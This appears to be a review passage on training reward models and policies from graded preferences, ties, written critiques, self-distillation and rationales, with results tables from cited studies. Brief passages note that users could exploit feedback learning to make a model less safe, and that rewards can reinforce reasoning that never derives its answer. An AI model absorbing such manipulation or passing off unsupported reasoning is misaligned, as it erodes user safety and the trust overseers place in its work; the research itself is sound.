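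A reward model could also predict ties explicitly. Rao and Kupper's 1967 version of Bradley–Terry gives ties their own probability, and is equivalent to ordinal regression with one threshold on each side of zero. Liu and colleagues think predicting ties is unnecessary, because reinforcement learning uses the scores and doesn't need the probability of a tie.

To test the theory, they simulated annotators with a 27-billion-parameter reward model. They converted its scores into probabilities, softened so that the preferred response typically had a 60–70% chance of winning, and drew binary, three-level and five-level labels from them. They then trained two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, five times on each kind of label. They tested the trained models on *RewardBench* (2024), an external set of prompts that each have a better and a worse response. The figures are the percentage of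 pairs on which the trained model scored the better response higher.

| Labels | Llama, held-out pairs | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out pairs | Gemma, RewardBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binary | 93.3 | 76.7 | 93.7 | 82.4 |
| Three levels | 93.6 | 80.2 | 93.8 | 85.8 |
| Five levels | 93.7 | 81.0 | 93.7 | 85.8 |
| Exact probability | 93.8 | 81.9 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

Grades made almost no difference on pairs like those in training. On RewardBench they added about 4 points, and most of that gain came from adding a tie option. But these labels were constructed to be right on average, and human grades may not be. The simulated annotator was also the top model on RewardBench at the time, so finer labels passed on more of its judgement.

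A second experiment held the training set at 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties. Replacing a quarter of the decided pairs with ties raised accuracy on held-out pairs by about 1 point for both models. RewardBench accuracy hardly changed for Llama and rose from 83.2% to 84.9% for Gemma, but with half the pairs tied, both models scored slightly below their starting points. The loss on held-out pairs changed much more, falling from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama and from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma. Models trained without ties usually picked the right winner but were far too confident. Training only on ties failed because a model can fit such data perfectly by giving every response the same score.

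### Results with human grades

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues dropped ties, the 22% of pairs whose average grade rounded to zero, because they considered these labels unreliable. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,766 of the remaining pairs. On RewardBench, the plain and margin losses both reached 91.5%, and the weighted loss reached 92.7%. Weighting added 3.2 points on Chat-Hard, which tests fine distinctions between good answers, and 2.7 points on safety, but lowered the reasoning score by 1.9 points.

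A model that Wang and colleagues trained only to predict annotators' 0-to-4 ratings of single responses did as well, at 93.0%. Starting from that model and then training on the comparisons gave 92.7% with the plain loss, 93.0% with the margin and 93.7% with the weight, so the weighted grades seemed to add something to the ratings. They saw no similar improvement when they trained policies with the same three losses in DPO. The three policies scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on the Arena-Hard benchmark, each with a margin of error of nearly 3 points.

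Afsharrad and colleagues compared more methods on smaller models. They trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on each of two NVIDIA datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested them on RewardBench and RM-Bench, another reward-model benchmark. This gave 12 comparisons of the methods. The table shows accuracies averaged over the models and datasets.

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Contests won, out of 12 |
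| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% | 1 |
| Weight | 76.8% | 62.0% | 2 |
| Soft label | 73.8% | 59.9% | 1 |
| Ordinal likelihood, symmetric thresholds | 78.5% | 63.8% | 7 |
| Ordinal likelihood, separate thresholds | 75.1% | 60.1% | 0 |
| All-threshold | 75.3% | 60.7% | 1 |

The symmetric likelihood loss did best overall, but the older methods won a third of the comparisons. On RewardBench, with models trained on HelpSteer2, it scored 84.3% with Llama, against 80.2% for the margin. It scored 77.9% with Mistral, against 80.0% for the weight, and 76.8% with Zephyr, against 80.7% for the soft label. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The other two ordinal losses did no better than the methods that use hand-picked numbers, which suggests that learning the thresholds isn't enough to make a better reward model.

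These comparisons also leave out the plain loss, so they test how to use grades, not whether to use them. Afsharrad and colleagues did make one direct comparison with the plain loss, using Llama trained on HelpSteer2. The plain model made 433 errors on RewardBench and the symmetric likelihood model made 282. This is a bigger improvement than any Wang and colleagues found, though it also comes from one run. The average error also shrank by 87%, from 3.83 points to 0.50. That figure overstates the improvement, because the penalty on thresholds keeps the ordinal model's scores small, while nothing comparable limits the plain model's. A fair comparison would divide each error by the typical gap between that model's scores.

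The ordinal model can also predict the grade itself, on a seven-step scale from "A is much better" through "the same" to "B is much better". On held-out HelpSteer3 pairs, it predicted the exact grade about 55% of the time and was within one grade about 85% of the time. On the HelpSteer2 test set, those figures were 29.7% and 72.5%. Being within one grade is an easy target, since a model that always predicted "the same" would achieve it on roughly 55% of HelpSteer2 pairs, the share with a final grade of "the same" or "slightly better". Still, the ordinal model clearly learned something about the strength of preferences.

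Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds to finished reward models trained with the older losses. The best of these models predicted within one grade of the correct label 48.7% of the time, which is worse than always answering "the same". A reward model probably has to learn the grades during training to predict how strong a preference is.

### Why Meta dropped the margin

Meta's own test of the margin on Llama 2 showed only a small benefit. The table gives the reward model's accuracy on held-out helpfulness comparisons, split by the annotator's grade.

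| Margins, from top grade to bottom | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

Accuracy rose by half a point on average and by up to 1.6 points on the pairs that differed most, which Meta considered the most important. The larger margins slightly reduced accuracy on the closest pairs. They also split the scores into a high group and a low group, and Meta warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes in the reward distribution.

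A year later, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported that Meta had removed the margin because of "diminishing improvements after data scaling". One plausible reason is that a reward model trained on enough comparisons can learn which gaps are wide without a margin, as the Llama 2 model had partly done. Pairs with a wide gap also became rarer as Meta's models improved. During the Llama 2 project, the share of "significantly better" labels fell from batch to batch while the share of near-ties rose.

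The decision is evidence against margins more than against grades in general. In NVIDIA's test from scratch, margins also did no better than the plain loss, while weights did help. Meta kept collecting grades for Llama 3, again on four levels. It trained on the pairs that annotators marked "significantly better" or "better" and discarded those with similar responses, which amounts to a weight of 1 for the top two grades and 0 for the others. Liu and colleagues criticise this for wasting labels that took annotators time to produce. If their argument about ties is right, discarding these pairs could also make the reward model overconfident about close pairs.

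Laboratories have published less about what they have done since. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data from 2025 still record the strength of each preference, on seven levels from −3 to 3. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes training Apple's reward model on preferences together with grades for single responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists the margin as a common extension of the loss, but with one fixed value for every pair, which requires no grades.

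Other researchers take the margin from the reward model instead of annotators. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) sets it according to the model's confidence, to avoid paying for human grading. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) also adopts an adaptive margin, after finding that a margin slightly improved the separation of similar responses and that soft labels did not.

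## Written critiques as a signal for the model that writes the answers

A grade can enter a training loss as a number. A critique is a piece of text, so developers have to turn it into something a loss can use before a model can learn from it. They have four main ways of doing this:

- The model rewrites its answer to follow the critique, then learns to imitate the rewrite.
- The model learns to answer without the critique as it would after reading it. Researchers call this self-distillation.
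- The model learns to predict the critique.
- The model learns which answers attract which comments, and users then ask it for an answer that attracts praise.

The largest gains date from 2026 and come from critiques by other AI models. Critiques by people have also helped, but much less.

### Imitating a rewrite

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, tested the first method on summaries of Reddit posts. For each of 5,000 posts, an annotator read a summary by an instruction-tuned GPT-3 and described its most important shortcoming. The same GPT-3 then wrote five new summaries with the critique in its prompt, and estimated how likely each one was to have followed the critique. The likeliest became a training example for another version of GPT-3, which learned by reducing

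−log π(rewrite | post),

where π is the probability that the model gives to the rewrite.

In the ibuprofen example, the model would receive the user's question, response A and the critique about the blood-pressure tablets. One rewrite might open with a clear warning, while another might add "see a doctor if you have concerns" at the end. If the selection works, it picks the first one. Training then uses only the user's question and the chosen rewrite, so the model has to learn to give the warning without seeing the critique. But training raises the probability of every word in the rewrite, including any cheerful headings and dosage advice left over from response A.

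People compared the resulting summaries with ones the annotators had written. The table shows how often they preferred the model's summary, with ties counting as half.

| Method | Preferred to the human summary |
| --- | --- |
| Imitate the rewrites | 36.0% |
| Imitate human summaries | 35.4% |
| Pick the best of 64 summaries with a reward model trained on comparisons | 45.1% |
| Imitate the rewrites, then pick the best of 64 | 50.8% |

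Comparisons did better than critiques here, but the reward model chose from 64 summaries for each post, whereas the model that imitated rewrites wrote only one. Comparing the two methods that chose from 64 is fairer. Adding the rewrites raised the figure from 45.1% to 50.8%, which suggests that the critiques taught something the comparisons had not, though the two methods also used different versions of GPT-3.

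Rewriting gave much of its benefit even without the critique. People preferred the new summary to the original 63.9% of the time when GPT-3 had seen the critique, and 59.4% when it had only been told to improve the summary. The critique made the improvements more relevant. Rewrites fixed the main problem the critique raised 49.6% of the time, against 30.8% without the critique. Choosing the best of five rewrites raised the 49.6% to 57.4%, so the chosen rewrites still often failed to fix that problem.

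GPT-3 was also a weak judge of its own rewrites. The rewrite it chose beat a random one 56.0% of the time, while the longest rewrite did so 65.0% of the time. Length was a good guide on this task because 77% of the critiques were about missing information. On other tasks, choosing the longest rewrite could train a model to pad its answers.

### Self-distillation

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, score the rewrites instead of imitating them all. The model answers a question several times, receives a critique of each answer, and tries again with the critique in its prompt. Each second attempt y then gets an advantage,

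A(y) = R(y) − (average R of the first attempts),

where R is a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If A(y) is positive, training makes y more likely as a *first* answer to the bare question. If it is negative, training makes y less likely.

Suppose the model answers the ibuprofen question eight times and includes the warning about the tablets twice, so the average reward is 0.25. After the critiques, seven of the eight second attempts include the warning. Subtracting the first attempts' average gives those seven an advantage of 0.75 and the other −0.25. Reinforcement learning more often subtracts the average reward of the attempts being scored, which here are the second attempts. If all eight had included the warning, that rule would give each an advantage of zero, and the model would learn nothing from them even though most of its first attempts were wrong.

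The second attempts come from a model that has seen the critique, so they aren't a fair sample of what it would write without one. The standard correction multiplies each attempt's advantage by the ratio of its probability without the critique to its probability with it. This ratio is a product over all the words, so small changes per word can change it greatly. If each of 200 words is 2% less likely without the critique, the ratio is about 0.018. Song and colleagues found that training was more stable and the results better without the correction, so they leave it out and accept some bias.

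This method needs a reward as well as a critique. For puzzles, a program can check the answer. For medical advice, someone would have to judge whether each second attempt was good enough, because the critique covers only the first.

Another form of self-distillation needs neither a second attempt nor a reward. It appears in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), and Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, apply it to real conversations. The model goes back over its original answer and calculates, for each token (a word or part of a word),

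A(token) = log π(token | question, critique, earlier tokens) − log π(token | question, earlier tokens).

Tokens that become less likely once the critique is in the prompt get a negative advantage, so training makes the model produce them less often. In one example, a user wants a yes or no on whether water is wet, receives a full sentence, and complains. With the complaint in the prompt, the words after "YES" become less likely, so they get a negative advantage.

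Suppose the model gives "safe" a probability of 40% after "Ibuprofen is" in response A, and 10% once it has read the critique. The advantage for "safe" is log(0.10 / 0.40), or −1.39. The words in a heading about dosage might be almost equally likely with or without the critique, so training would barely change their probabilities. Scoring each word this way is more precise than imitating a whole rewrite, at least when the critique changes the probabilities of only the words it should.

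*The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compared the effects of putting a step-by-step critique or a correct solution in a model's prompt. Kara and Ersoy trained a small model on 282 mathematics problems and tested it 12 times on each of 30 others. The trained model got 35.8% of answers right with the critique in the prompt and 30.6% with the correct solution. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 19.7%. The correct solution was worded differently from the model's own work, so it lowered the probability of the model's good steps as well as its bad ones.

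Their critiques avoided this by copying the correct steps word for word and rewriting only the wrong ones, which makes them closer to edits than to critiques. When a critique only said that a step was correct, without copying it, the model's correct words lost probability too. Human critics rarely copy out the parts they liked. In the 24 conversations that Kleine Buening and colleagues illustrate, the signal looks better targeted, even with ordinary complaints from users, but these examples are hand-picked. Kara and Ersoy's scores are also somewhat inflated, because they chose each method's best checkpoint using the same 30 problems they tested on.

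### Predicting the critique

Song and colleagues' other method trains the model to write the critique itself. It adds a second loss to reinforcement learning,

−λ × log π(critique | question, answer),

where λ sets how much the critiques count. The model might read the ibuprofen question and response A, for instance, and learn to write that the answer ignores the tablets. It never has to produce a better answer for this loss to fall, so it isn't obvious why its answers should improve.

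The argument is that rewards are scarce when a task is hard. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, it needs about a thousand attempts to get a useful signal from a reward for correct answers, but every failed attempt can have a critique. Song and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that predicting critiques changes parts of its internal representation that rewards barely affect. They don't prove that these changes lead to better answers, so the case for the method depends on experiments.

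In an earlier, unsuccessful attempt, Scheurer and colleagues trained GPT-3 to write a critique of a summary and then a better summary. People preferred the result to the human summary only 26.1% of the time, compared with 36.0% when the model was trained only to imitate rewrites. The critique-writing model had to write a critique before every answer and had no reward to learn from, whereas the model in Song and colleagues' method can answer directly. It can also criticise and revise its own answers, though the improvement levels off after a few rounds. *ReLook* (2025), which trains models to build web pages, adds a similar loss with a small weight, usually 0.1, to encourage self-criticism.

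### Asking for an answer that gets praise

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, put the critique in the prompt and train the model to produce the answer that received it. The training data pairs good answers with praise, bad answers with complaints, and many answers with a mixture of both. After training, a user can put the feedback they want the answer to merit in the prompt, such as "correct, efficient and compact" for a piece of code.

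With enough data, the trained model follows Bayes' rule:

π(answer | question, praise) ∝ π₀(answer | question) × P(praise | question, answer),

where π₀ is the original model. Suppose the original model warns about the tablets in 10% of its answers. A reviewer praises the warning in 80% of the answers that contain it, and mistakenly in 1% of the others. If the user asks for an answer that earns this praise, the share with a warning rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.009), or about 90%.

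The method's main attraction is that nobody has to decide whether "redundant but correct" deserves a higher score than "compact but full of typos". But it can only increase the probability of answers the original model already gives. If π₀ never gives the warning, multiplying by the chance of praise leaves the warning's probability at zero. Luo and colleagues expect language models to overcome this limit by combining comments they have seen separately, much as an image generator can draw a banana surfing on the ocean. The researchers also run further rounds, in which the model answers with praise in its prompt and receives new comments on the results. In pilot experiments, the method matched or beat reinforcement learning with numerical rewards.

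### What critiques add to reinforcement learning

Song and colleagues ran the most extensive comparison. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with critiques from Qwen3-235B, which is about 30 times larger. The standard method they tested was GRPO, which rewards an answer according to how much better it is than the model's other answers to the same question. They also tried GRPO on whole conversations, with a critique between the first and second attempts. The table shows how well each model did on its first attempt, with no critique available.

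| Test | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with critiques in the conversation | Self-distillation | Critique prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix (distances in a grid) | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path (routes through a grid) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, after training on DeepMath | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
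| AIME 2024, after training on DAPO | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| LitBench stories, out of 10 | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench, out of 10 | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains on the logic and route puzzles are very large. Putting critiques in the conversation produced no similar gains on these puzzles. It taught the model to use a critique when it had one, but did not improve its first attempts. Binary Matrix is an exception, since this simpler approach already reached 95% on it. The gains in mathematics are much smaller. AIME has only 30 questions, so the difference between 5.8% and 8.8% is less than one question.

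Other models graded the writing tasks. A method that revises text without training the model scored 8.25 on LitBench, so much of the improvement in stories didn't require training. However, the same method did worse than the untrained model on WritingBench.

Self-distillation did clearly worse when Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the first attempt was correct, so the details in the critiques mattered.

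Some of those details included the correct answer. In one example, Llama's answer is that no route exists through a grid, and the critique lists every square on the way to the destination. In another, Llama adds two numbers wrongly, and the critique gives the correct total. Some of the benefit may therefore come from Llama learning from a much stronger model's solutions. Training Llama directly on Qwen's solutions would help separate this effect from that of the criticism itself, but the baselines didn't include this.

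*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) gives some reason to think critiques help even without a stronger critic. A model trained on critiques it wrote itself kept most of the advantage over GRPO that "oracle" critiques had given. Compared with a placebo critique, taken from a different problem, a real critique in the prompt made the model less likely to continue an error and more likely to start correcting it. Showing the model the correct solution didn't have this effect. The effect shrank a lot when the critique quoted the faulty sentence without explaining why it was wrong, and in a larger model it could reverse.

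### When a critique doesn't help

Imitating rewrites and self-distillation both assume that the model can act on a critique. In 2023 this was true only of very large models. Scheurer and colleagues told versions of GPT-3 to remove specific offensive words from a sentence and change nothing else. The version with 175 billion parameters succeeded 38.5% of the time, the one with 6.7 billion 8.2%, and the one with 1 billion 1.7%. Small models have improved greatly since then, and Kara and Ersoy used one with only 1.7 billion parameters. However, they left out problems that it could never solve. When the model failed completely, the critic wrote out a full solution, and the training signal became as unfocused as it was with a reference solution.

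The effect of a failed rewrite on training depends on the method. A model trained to imitate rewrites relearns the fault that the rewrite failed to fix. In Song and colleagues' version of self-distillation, if every first and second attempt is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the model doesn't change. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a separate teacher model scores the student's work, and a critique is used only if it is valid. Otherwise the student learns from the teacher in the ordinary way.

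A wrong critique is more dangerous when nothing checks whether the rewrite is correct. Suppose an annotator who doesn't know about the interaction says that response B should drop its warning and explain the dosage. Scheurer and colleagues' selection step picks the rewrite that best follows the critique, so it would favour the one that removes the warning most thoroughly. A reward for correct answers would catch this, but only if whoever sets the reward knows about the interaction.

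Even then, the reward may not penalize bad reasoning. In one of Song and colleagues' logic puzzles, the second attempt correctly identifies who is lying, but its 14 steps never derive the answer. They describe truth tables and contradictions in general terms, then state the result. Training would reward this reasoning along with the correct answer.

A critique can also fix one fault and introduce another. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) shows this with an image generator. When an image missed something the user had requested, a critic rewrote the prompt to correct it. Some critics also habitually made other changes, such as adding a sunset. After self-distillation, the share of images with sunsets rose from 2.2% to over 80%, while the images matched their prompts little better than before or even worse. A method designed to pass on only the correction improved the results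 and produced almost no sunsets. Similarly, if a critic recommended a doctor in every medical critique, a text model trained on its rewrites might start sending people to the doctor for minor cuts.

### Critiques from programs and from people

Critiques of code can come from running it, as error messages or reports of failed tests. These are usually accurate about whatever the tests cover, and they let a model learn from its failures on a problem before it has ever solved it. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* uses them for competitive programming. A coding agent can often run tests itself after training too, so the model has less need to learn to work without this feedback.

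*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) found no benefit from such reports on KernelBench, a test of writing fast code for graphics processors. Self-distillation scored 26.3% with reports in the prompt and 30.4% without them. The paper suggests that the reports were redundant because the code's speed already provided a detailed reward. But the prompt included the error messages without the code that caused them, which would make them hard to use.

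Critiques from people are less tidy, and collecting them is expensive. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this expense by using 14,000 existing chatbot conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and treating each user message as a comment on the answer before it. An earlier project had filtered the collection for signs of feedback and kept only about 3% of it, so most of these conversations contained some. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, and for a second run on 14,000 conversations chosen at random.

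| Benchmark | Before training | Filtered conversations | Random conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, mathematics and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small but consistent on the filtered conversations, even though users were commenting on answers from older OpenAI models. The gains mostly disappear on random conversations. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, rising from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on mathematics and coding. Kleine Buening and colleagues think smaller models are worse at interpreting what users say. Their main results compare each model with itself before training, so they don't show whether preference comparisons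 drawn from the same conversations would have worked as well.

Researchers disagree about how useful users' written comments are. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), a large model rewrote answers using the user's comment and also wrote new answers from scratch. A reward model preferred the new answers. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) got the same result with a large model but attributes it to the evaluation. It found that user comments led to more changes in substance and fewer in style. If that is right, an automatic judge could miss the improvements users requested.

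Learning from users also gives them influence over the model. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a model with simulated users who liked short, casual answers, and after 50 interactions it beat its original version more than 85% of the time. When the users' preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. Comments on unrelated topics had little effect because they hardly changed the probability of the original answer. But the method treats a relevant comment from someone trying to make the model less safe the same way as an honest correction, and Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could exploit this.

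## Critiques and rationales as extra material for a reward model

Critiques can help to train a reward model as well as a policy. In 2024 researchers tried three ways of adding critiques or rationales to training on comparisons:

- The reward model reads a critique of an answer before scoring it.
- The reward model writes its own critique, then scores the answer with the critique in view.
- The policy trains on comparisons with DPO and also learns to explain why one response won.

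Each method beat plain comparisons in early tests. But language models wrote the critiques and rationales, so the gains may have little to do with people's reasons for their preferences.

### Reading a critique before scoring

At the AI company Cohere, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, had a language model write a short critique of each response. The critic saw neither the other response nor the human label. The reward model then read each response with its critique attached, and trained on

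−log σ(r(winner, its critique) − r(loser, its critique) − m).

This is Meta's margin loss with critiques added, and m grows with the annotator's grade.

In the ibuprofen example, a plain reward model has to detect that response A never mentions the blood-pressure tablets. With critiques, its input could include "The answer ignores the user's medication" right after the response, and it would then only need to learn that such remarks usually go with losing answers. The drawback is that the reward model needs a critic every time it scores a response, not only during training.

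Ye and colleagues used 5,000 human-labeled pairs, six critics and three starting models. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over its four categories.

| Critic | Llama 2 7B base | Command 35B base | Command R 35B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.7% | 56.5% | 69.5% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 47.0% | 57.3% | 61.2% |
| Command R | 51.6% | 59.2% | 65.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.9% | 57.6% | 61.9% |
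| Llama 2 70B Chat | 52.9% | 59.2% | 64.8% |
| Command R+ | 54.7% | 61.4% | 61.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58.0% | 68.0% | 70.4% |

GPT-4 Turbo's critiques helped most, adding 8.3 and 11.5 points for the two base models. The poor critiques from Llama 2 7B Chat lowered the smallest reward model's score by 2.7 points. Command R had already been trained on a large amount of preference data, and five of the six critics lowered its score by as much as 8.4 points. On PandaLM, a separate test with 762 prompts, all six lowered its accuracy, from 63% to between 51% and 55%.

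The plain models in this experiment were easy to beat. On RewardBench's ordinary chat prompts, the two that started from base models picked the better response only 20% and 25% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Gains over such weak models may not hold for good ones.

### Writing the critique, then scoring

Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, removed the need for a separate critic. Their reward model, CLoud, has one output that writes text and another that gives a score. It first learns to imitate critiques by a stronger model, Llama 3.1 405B. Next it writes its own critiques of the training responses, and these replace the stronger model's. Finally it trains on

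−log σ(r(winner, its critique) − r(loser, its critique)) − λ × log π(both critiques),

where the second term has the same form as Song and colleagues' critique-prediction loss. It keeps up the model's ability to write critiques.

On RewardBench, CLoud beat a plain reward model trained on the same labels by 4.65 points when both started from Llama 3 8B, and by 5.84 points with Llama 3 70B. The gains were much smaller when Ankner and colleagues had each reward model pick the best of 16 answers to prompts from Arena-Hard. CLoud's picks did better than the plain model's by 1.84 percentage points with the 8B model and by 0.89 with the 70B model.

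Replacing the stronger model's critiques was essential. When Ankner and colleagues trained the scoring part on the original critiques instead, the Arena-Hard results fell by 3.31 and 1.56 points, more than the gain over the plain model. The scoring part had probably learned to rely on better critiques than the ones it would later use.

At Meta, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, did without a stronger model altogether. In their method, Critic-RM, Llama 3.1 70B writes ten critiques of each response and gives a score from 1 to 10 with each. A pair stays in the training set only if the preferred response has the higher average score. The model then either summarises the ten critiques or ranks them and keeps the best two. Training minimises

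λ × (critique loss) + (1 − λ) × (scoring loss),

where λ is 1 during the first pass through the data and falls from 1 to 0.1 during the second. Writing critiques improves with practice on varied examples, while scoring tends to overfit if the model goes through the comparisons more than once. Keeping λ constant or reversing the order gave worse results.

Yu and colleagues also rebuilt the two earlier designs and trained everything on the same mixture of human-labelled and synthetic pairs. The table shows RewardBench accuracy.

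| Method | Chat | Chat-Hard | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain reward model | 98.3% | 74.5% | 88.0% | 83.8% | 86.4% |
| Reading a critique (Ye and colleagues) | 97.6% | 76.8% | 88.5% | 86.3% | 87.3% |
| CLoud | 98.0% | 75.6% | 87.6% | 89.0% | 87.6% |
| Critic-RM, summarised critiques | 98.0% | 77.0% | 88.9% | 94.5% | 89.6% |
| Critic-RM, ranked critiques | 97.5% | 79.6% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 90.5% |

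With a strong starting model and more data, the two earlier designs gained only about 1 point, while Critic-RM gained 3.2 to 4.1 points. Its abstract reports an improvement of 3.7% to 7.3%. But the lower figure is the 3.2-point gain as a percentage of the baseline score of 86.4, and the upper figure comes from a comparison with Llama 3.1 405B, which was not trained on these pairs. On three other benchmarks, Critic-RM beat the plain model by 1 to 5 points.

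More than half of the RewardBench gain came from safety prompts. Cleaner data may also explain some of the gain if the plain model trained on the unfiltered pairs, because the filter discards pairs whose labels don't match Llama's judgment, and some of those labels were probably wrong. A reward model can also score high without critiques. Ye and colleagues' list of RewardBench leaders from October 2024 includes a 70-billion-parameter NVIDIA reward model that wrote no critiques and averaged 94.1%.

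### Explaining the choice in DPO

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, added rationales to DPO. They begin with the probability of seeing both a choice and the reason for it, which is the probability of the choice times the probability of the reason given the choice. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum:

DPO loss − γ × log π(rationale | prompt, both responses, which one won).

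The constant γ, usually 2 in the experiments, sets how much the rationale counts. For the ibuprofen pair, the policy would learn to favour B over A as usual. It would also learn, separately, to write that B is better because it warns about the tablets. After training, the policy answers questions without writing a rationale.

Just and colleagues mostly used Mistral 7B Instruct, which wrote the rationales itself after they told it which response had won. They trained it on up to 12,000 pairs from each of two public datasets, Orca and UltraFeedback, and GPT-4o judged the results on 512 test prompts. On both datasets, the model trained with rationales eventually beat the one trained with plain DPO more than 60% of the time. Rationales also helped ORPO, a related method that needs no reference model. The version with rationales won 55% of comparisons and lost 43%.

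However, GPT-4o was prompted to pick the response that was "more helpful, harmless, and concise". On Orca, the plain DPO policy's answers were on average more than five times as long as those of the policy trained with rationales, so brevity alone could have decided many comparisons. Two other tests suggest that brevity doesn't explain the whole improvement. Rationales also raised length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, and accuracy on trivia questions was 0.8 to 1.6 points higher than with plain DPO.

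### How many comparisons the text replaced

All but one of these projects reported how many plain comparisons their method could replace:

| Method | Pairs with added text | Plain pairs needed to match it | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critiques by Command R or Llama 2 70B Chat | 5,000 | about 62,000 | 12 |
| Critiques by Command R+ | 5,000 | about 90,000 | 18 |
| Critiques by GPT-4 Turbo | 5,000 | more than 200,000 | over 40 |
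| Critic-RM | 10% of the training set | more than the full set | over 10 |
| DPO with rationales | 3,000 | 9,000 | 3 |

Ye and colleagues' claim that one good critique is worth about 40 comparisons comes from the GPT-4 Turbo row. Each response has its own critique, so the claim is strictly about one pair with two critiques.

These ratios are much less precise than they look. Ye and colleagues built plain training sets of only four sizes, from 5,000 to 200,000 pairs, and interpolated the other figures. The curve between those sizes is so flat that the gap of about 2 points in accuracy between Command R's critiques and Command R+'s translates to 28,000 comparisons. All the ratios come from the Command 35B base model. With Command R as the base model, most critiques would have had a negative value. The benefit also shrank as data grew, and with 200,000 pairs the plain reward model roughly matched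 the one that read Command R+'s critiques.

The threefold reduction in preference pairs from using rationales depends on the target win rate. Plain DPO levelled off after 9,000 Orca pairs, at a win rate of about 60% against the starting model. The policy trained with rationales reached that rate with 3,000 pairs and went on to 66%, which plain DPO did not reach with any amount of data tested.

### Reasons, borrowed knowledge or extra computation

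A critique can make a reward model more accurate without conveying anyone's reasons for a choice. If the critic is a stronger model, the reward model may infer the critic's verdict from the tone of the critique. Writing also lets a model do more computation before it scores an answer. A model that first writes 200 words about the answer can check it step by step, whereas a plain reward model scores it after one reading.

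Most of the gains from GPT-4 Turbo's critiques could come from the knowledge they pass on to the reward model. Yu and colleagues list the same version of GPT-4 as scoring 86.0% on RewardBench when it judges the pairs itself. Reward models given its critiques scored between 58% and 70%, so they left much of that knowledge unused. Critiques could lower scores when the critic had no advantage over the reward model. A reward model that started from Command R dropped from 69.5% to 65.8% when given critiques by Command R. Knowledge isn't the only factor, though, because critiques by the larger Command R+ lowered its score even further.

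Ye and colleagues argue that critiques do more than transfer knowledge. To check this, they asked Command R+ to grade each test response from 0 to 10. It was right on only 6.7% of the reasoning pairs, far below both their own reward models and chance. Command R+ most likely gave both responses the same grade on most pairs, which counted as an error, so the test doesn't show that it knew less than the reward models. When Command R+ wrote a critique before grading, its accuracy on these pairs rose to 36.9%, which suggests that extra computation helps.

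Critic-RM's results are harder to attribute to knowledge from another model, since it wrote its own critiques. Extra computation could still explain them. Averaging the scores from 32 critiques of an answer, instead of using one, added another 0.5 to 0.9 points. A fairer comparison would also give the plain reward model more computation, for instance by averaging several plain models, but neither Yu and colleagues nor Ankner and colleagues report such a comparison.

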